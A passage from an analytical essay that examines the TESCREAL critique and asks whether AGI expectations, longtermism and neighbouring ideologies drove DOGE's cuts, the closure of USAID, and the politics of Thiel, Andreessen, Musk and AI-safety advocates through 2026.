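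Farrell heard this from someone close to DOGE soon after the 2024 election. He asked whether firing so many experts would endanger national security, and the person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026. In an earlier post, *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell says that this person had no formal affiliation with DOGE.

Farrell and Shalizi also quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shortly before he joined the White House, Ball wrote that chief executives would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask "how high?" He thought AI might also make the "unitary executive" more achievable than anyone had imagined. Under this theory, the president has absolute control of the powers that the Constitution and Congress grant him.

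Farrell and Shalizi think this theory misunderstands bureaucracy. Officials constantly have to choose between goals that cannot be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, for instance, the Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against getting immediate help to the unemployed. Such choices are political, and an AI that optimises for a goal cannot determine which goal should give way, however capable it becomes.

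The argument is less secure as history, because the evidence shows that people near DOGE and elsewhere in the administration were thinking this way, but not that Musk fired anyone for this reason. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that AGI speculation is not solely to blame and that "there are many overlapping causes". Farrell's companion post, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, also names Nick Land and effective accelerationism as influences. He also says he would be "startled" to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading neoreactionary manifestos online.

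Someone can expect AGI next year without sharing longtermists' concern for the people of the next million years. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the belief that AGI is close influenced DOGE, but longtermism, the moral theory that Torres and Troy worry about, may have played no part.

In Salvaggio's account, AI plays a large role even if no one at DOGE believes in it. Writing less than three weeks after the inauguration, he called AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses". When a politician who wants to abolish an office says that AI can do the work, the debate shifts from whether the office should go to how the software would replace it. The software only has to look like a plausible rival to human judgement until the staff have gone and taken their knowledge with them. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can then turn the institution to any purpose, and when the system fails, the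 government needs the technology companies to fix it. Salvaggio calls this a coup because it takes decisions about spending away from Congress.

Shedd's remarks to his staff fit this account. He told them that a shrinking government with many programmes still to run was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". But most of Salvaggio's essay is a prediction, and DOGE was gone within a year. Salvaggio also argues that years of warnings about existential risk persuaded legislators that only Silicon Valley's technical elite could control AI. On this view, the ideas helped DOGE by making legislators more receptive to it, whatever Musk himself believed.

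Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) blames DOGE's failures with AI on its purposes. It argues that a different administration could have used the same technology to translate public services or to speed up disability decisions, which about 30,000 Americans die waiting for each year.

### Explanations that leave out the far future

Yarvin's plan to "retire all government employees" is closer to what DOGE did than anything Bostrom or MacAskill has written. Durán takes the resemblance as evidence of influence. Musk, however, justified deleting agencies in the name of democracy, which Yarvin wants to abolish. Musk had also already ordered mass layoffs at Twitter, so he did not need Yarvin to give him the idea.

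Vought had a motive that did not come from Silicon Valley. He was an architect of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, and he believes the president should have full control of the executive branch. That belief gives him a reason to remove officials who resist the president, whether or not a machine can do their work.

Musk also had a lot of money at stake. SpaceX, his rocket company, held $3.8 billion in federal contracts in 2024 and was NASA's largest private contractor, according to Brookings (2025), which also describes policy changes under Trump that favoured the company. Purdy notes that SpaceX won another $5.9 billion in government contracts two months after the "wood chipper" weekend. But Tesla's shares fell sharply while Musk was in Washington, and his wealth fell with them. His business interests are hard to separate from his beliefs, because SpaceX is both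 his company and his way of getting to Mars.

In *Muskism* (2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff focus less on Musk's motives than on the economic model he represents, much as Henry Ford represented Fordism. Fordism combined mass production with mass consumption. Public Seminar (2026) summarises Muskism as delivering sovereignty as a service through private infrastructure. Tarnoff told the Carnegie Endowment that Musk promises people and states more self-reliance if they use his systems, but that they then become dependent on those systems.

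Slobodian and Tarnoff therefore told Verfassungsblog (2026) that they don't regard DOGE as mainly an austerity programme. In *It's Musk's World Now*, Slobodian says that DOGE looks like a failure but succeeded in making the government depend on new AI tools for basic functions. This would explain how DOGE could matter despite saving so little. But his examples are military uses of Palantir's Maven and Anthropic's Claude, neither of which belongs to Musk. The government may have come to depend on AI tools without that being what Musk wanted from DOGE.

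### Could longtermism have justified closing USAID?

USAID is a good test because two of the ideologies in the acronym seem to imply opposite policies towards it. The agency paid for health programmes in poor countries, including work against malaria, which effective altruists have long regarded as one of the cheapest ways to save lives. According to the critics, longtermists would sacrifice such programmes for the sake of the far future.

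Prominent effective altruists condemned the cuts. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement, told Purdy that anyone "altruistic at all" would have paid more attention to the effect on hundreds of millions of people. MacAskill, a longtermist, replied that longtermism does not mean ignoring present suffering, and that protecting the future means maintaining international cooperation, "not dismantling the very institutions that make such cooperation possible".

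A critic can answer that MacAskill's own arithmetic allows what he rejects. On Bostrom's numbers, even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs any good an aid agency could do, but an equally tiny increase would be just as bad as the reduction is good. A strong longtermist would therefore judge the closing of USAID almost entirely by whether it made an existential catastrophe slightly more or less likely.

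Musk's argument about the debt could be a reason to think the cuts made humanity safer, if national bankruptcy really would stop humanity from settling Mars. But the sums are too small for that argument to work. Purdy puts the scrapped programmes at tens of billions of dollars, and even $75 billion would be only one per cent of the $7.5 trillion that Musk says the federal government spends each year. The cuts may also have made humanity less safe, through the loss of cooperation that MacAskill mentions and the danger of global disease, which Bostrom included in his list of threats in 2002. Nobody can calculate the balance with any confidence, which is Becker's complaint about this kind of reasoning. Longtermism could have justified the cuts only for someone who had already decided that they made humanity safer.

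Musk, who spoke for DOGE more than anyone else, defended its cuts mostly by talking about waste and fraud. He came closest to a philosophical argument in February 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the West suffered from "civilizational suicidal empathy" and that others were exploiting it. That is a claim about a present threat to Western civilisation, not about future generations. A longtermist would have admitted that people would suffer and argued that the future mattered more. When Musk told Patel about the resistance to DOGE's cuts, he said that fraudsters were making up heart-wrenching stories to keep their payments.

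## Do these ideologies, and the people grouped under them, belong together?

Musk has praised longtermism and often talks about the far future, so it is easy to see why critics put him in the TESCREAL bundle. It is less clear whether Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen belong there. Both have backed Trump, and both have attacked people who worry about AI risk, whom Gebru and Torres put in the same bundle.

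### Thiel's break with effective altruism

Thiel once funded the research he now condemns. The Thiel Foundation gave $1,627,000 to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to *Top Contributors*, a donor list that MIRI last updated in April 2026. Jaan Tallinn, another of the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres name, gave almost exactly the same amount. But MIRI lists the foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

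Thiel also spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. According to Morgan's *Effective Altruism Summit*, Thiel argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies than from spreading existing ones. Morgan, who had helped to start the movement in Oxford, asked him why technological progress was good at all. Thiel answered that a shift towards invention would benefit everyone, including people in poor countries. The talk presented Thiel's own theory of stagnation, and he could have given it to any audience.

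Thiel has since used that theory to explain his politics. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) discusses an interview he gave to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in June 2025. Thiel thinks that Western growth and science stalled in the 1970s, and in 2016 he hoped that Trump would at least start a conversation about why. He now calls that hope "a preposterous fantasy". He also said that Andreessen and others had partly come round to his view, and that this was "deeply linked" to Silicon Valley's turn away from the Democrats. If he is right, an idea outside the TESCREAL acronym helped turn them away from the Democrats.

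By August 2024 Thiel was openly hostile to his former allies. "I don't like the Effective Altruist people," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in a conversation that *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes. Yet he thought they were winning the argument about AI, and he agreed with part of it. He expected the industry's promises to turn out to be propaganda, and he didn't think a military AI race with China could end well. But he rejected global regulation of computing power as a remedy, because it sounded "even worse" to him than the danger.

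Thiel later gave this fear a theological form. He told Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about "existential risk nonstop" (quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*). *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the idea grew through four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, a repeat of the series near the Vatican the following March, and two co-written essays in the religious journal *First Things*. Thiel's Antichrist is a kindly administrator who uses fear of climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify worldwide regulation, with Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as his unwitting "legionnaires". Lichtenberg notes that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, but does not conclude that the theology is insincere.

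The best evidence for keeping Thiel in the bundle comes from the same Douthat interview. Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel then said "Yes", added that he would like us to "radically solve these problems", and went on to talk about ending death. What he said after the pause is more useful evidence than the pause itself, because it is plainly transhumanist. Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species, but that is a lot to infer from a hesitation.

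Whether Thiel is a TESCREAList depends on which of Torres's two definitions we use. He meets the looser one because he has had links to several of the seven ideologies, but he doesn't endorse most of them, and he regards the central worry of longtermism as a tool of the Antichrist.

### Andreessen's borrowed label

Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his own Twitter profile, but the word came from his critics, and he may have adopted it to mock them. His writings are better evidence of whether the label fits him, and they contain support for both answers.

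In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen counts existential risk among the enemies of progress, which would be odd for a longtermist. He also writes of "becoming fully human" through technology, in a passage quoted in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), and this is not obviously a wish to become something other than human. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he ranks AI with electricity and microchips, "and probably beyond those", but he is still comparing it to tools rather than describing a successor to humanity.

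Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who called the acronym a "bungle", thinks this difference matters. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan says that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world roughly as the internet did, while many AI-safety advocates expect an AI that could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the Sun's energy. Andreessen is hostile to these advocates. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026, he blamed an "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

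Torres regards this as a dispute between closely related camps, and told Religion News Service that the two sides "share most everything else". That is possible, so hostility alone cannot show that two people hold different ideologies. But Torres then has to identify what the two sides share.

### Shared premises or a single creed?

Brennan had already argued that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything, can only have their argument because they share some assumptions. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly take voting and free speech for granted, as a medieval peasant listening to them would notice. Brennan thinks TESCREAL is a useful name for such background assumptions, but that Torres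 wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as a believer in all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, though Brennan's later remark about Andreessen and the internet

 weakens it. If Andreessen expects nothing stranger than another internet, he does not share one of the four assumptions.

Brennan also accuses Torres of mistaking thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky has argued that torturing one person would be better than letting a speck of dust get into the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody will face that choice, and moral philosophers invent such cases to find out where their principles fail. According to Brennan, longtermist philosophers mostly treat arguments for killing people to reduce existential risk by a minuscule amount as paradoxes to resolve.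 People who devote their careers to AI safety usually think that AI may kill everyone within decades, so they have reason to worry even without considering trillions of future lives.

The best reply draws on Brennan's own concessions. Professional ethicists mostly ignore their conclusions outside the classroom, whereas effective altruists act on some of theirs, and Brennan admits that the danger comes from this. Members of the movement talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it leads them to something monstrous, but none of them can give a principle for where to stop. The movement therefore has no agreed rule to stop a billionaire who follows an argument further than everyone else. Still, every social movement does most of what Torres objects to, such as raising funds and seeking influence in government.

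James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the acronym from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they agree with some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but call the bundle a conspiracy theory that ties together incompatible philosophies and leaves out the progressive wing of each. They criticized the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

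Calling the TESCREAL critique a conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres rely mainly on what these people openly publish and fund, and a movement can contain incompatible doctrines, as socialism always has. The objection that these ideologies have progressive wings is stronger. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so transhumanism does not by itself lead people to support Trump.

The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres attack their critics on social media. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder" and that people have good reason to be upset by a movement this powerful and often racist. That reply doesn't address Lazar's point about history. Gebru and Torres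 accept that many AI researchers hold none of these views, which makes it harder to say how much of the field's history the bundle explains.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces the critics' talk of secular religion to twentieth-century theological arguments about whether people can build God's kingdom on Earth. Even if this is correct, an argument with a narrow religious origin can still be sound. By the same reasoning, transhumanism's descent from eugenics cannot settle whether transhumanists are wrong today.

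James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the tech billionaires' ambitions. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, the novelist Charles Stross had complained that rich men were trying to make the books of their youth come true. Pethokoukis replies in *Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing* (2024) that these men have done a great deal for society. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* adds that Stross warns of dystopias but lists projects, such as settling Mars, that are hard to describe as dystopian.

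Neither reply addresses the critics' political complaint, which is about who should decide whether such projects go ahead. *Accelerating to Where?*, a New Atlantis review of Pethokoukis's futurism, finds the same gap in his vision, in which "politics no longer really matters".

### Do AI-safety advocates want posthumans too?

Torres gave the fullest case for a shared goal in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The book calls for a halt to the race to build superintelligence. Torres argues that the book's title lacks a qualification, because the two men oppose building superintelligence soon, not for ever. MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to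 do so safely. The magazine Arc, which cites Torres's review, adds that Yudkowsky and Soares think our re-engineered descendants might be able to do this.

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no posthuman successors. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, because they count posthumans as part of "humanity". Yudkowsky has said, "It's not that I'm concerned about being replaced by a better organism." He worries that the replacement won't be better. He has also imagined a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers, with the Earth cleared of people and kept as a park.

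These quotations are good evidence that Yudkowsky wants a posthuman future, but weaker evidence that he would get rid of anyone who didn't want one. In the same conversation about the park, he says he can see the case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without upgrades to the brain. Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

Much of the dispute is about personal identity. Suppose someone uploads their mind, and the upload keeps their memories, personality and preferences. If the upload is still that person, everyone could move into computers without anybody dying, but if it is only a copy, doing so would end humanity. Brennan accepts that Torres is entitled to think the upload is a copy, but objects to Torres's contempt for people who disagree.

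The review also shows that a shared goal determines little about policy. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres doesn't think one is close. Torres proposes a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite one. Torres is therefore much closer to them than either side is to Andreessen on whether to ban superintelligence, the most important political question about AI.

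### How they vote and give

Effective altruists have objected especially to the suggestion that their movement supported Trump. One of them, commenting on Bialy's article about the "transhumanist ticket", described the results of searching the Effective Altruism Forum for Trump. A post endorsing him had no votes of agreement and 42 of disagreement. Another, which included the argument that a second Trump term would damage liberal democracy more than the first, had 11 votes of agreement and two of disagreement. The commenter also mentioned a survey in which most effective altruists identified as liberal, and pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, had given a lot of money to the Democrats.

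Bialy replied that he had never claimed that most effective altruists backed Trump, only that "many" people who describe themselves as adherents did. He cited Thiel, because of the 2013 summit, and Musk, because he had praised MacAskill's book. The reader answered that neither man calls himself an effective altruist and that two people are not many. The reader's argument was stronger. Forum votes are a poor substitute for a proper poll, but they all support the same conclusion, and Bialy's only examples of effective altruists who supported Trump were two men whose membership was disputed. Moskovitz is a further difficulty, because Gebru and Torres list him among the TESCREAL billionaires.

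Silicon Valley's voters did not follow its billionaires either. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reports that Santa Clara County, which contains most of the valley, voted for Kamala Harris by 68 per cent to 28. The county had swung 8 points towards Trump, but so had California as a whole. The head of the county's Republican Party said few of its new members came from the tech industry. These figures cover all the county's voters, not just people who work on AI, so they cannot show how believers in these ideologies voted. They do show that the turn to Trump was mostly among the valley's leaders. If nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects digital minds to replace us, as Torres says, that expectation did not make most people there Republicans.

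### The fights of 2026

In 2026, people Torres groups together took opposite sides on government policy. Torres describes Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as "essentially an EA company" because many of its founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism. In June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This does not prove an ideological quarrel, since OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request.

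The argument over slowing AI down is better evidence of whether these people belong together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Musk and Altman supported him. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who belongs with Musk and Thiel to the so-called PayPal Mafia, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Axios reported these reactions in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

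Musk was then giving record sums to help Republicans keep Congress. He was therefore supporting both Trump's party and a slowdown in AI, while one of Trump's advisers fought the main proposal for achieving that slowdown. Being grouped under TESCREAL did not predict which side any of these men would take, though Torres can still say that they all want a civilisation among the stars.

### Conservatives against transhumanism

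Some of the fiercest attacks on these ideas now come from the right. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* (2025) divides Trump's coalition into humanists, such as his former strategist Steve Bannon, and transhumanists, such as Thiel, Andreessen and Vance. Its evidence includes Vance's statement in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". It also describes how Andreessen answered Pope Leo XIV's call for moral discernment in AI with a mocking meme, which he later deleted.

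None of this has much to do with becoming posthuman. Chronicles uses "transhumanist" to mean someone who wants to speed up AI, a definition that would exclude Yudkowsky.

In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) adopts Gebru and Torres's acronym. He calls TESCREAL a religion and "an ape of Catholicism", because its followers expect technology to save them and want to build heaven on Earth. He acknowledges that most people given the label reject it, but thinks their words and actions justify it. His opening examples are Altman and Amodei, who build powerful AI while warning that it could end the world. Thiel, whom *Chronicles* attacks in the name of humanism, has reportedly extended his theory of the Antichrist to Pope Leo, on the grounds that the pope is open to regulating AI.
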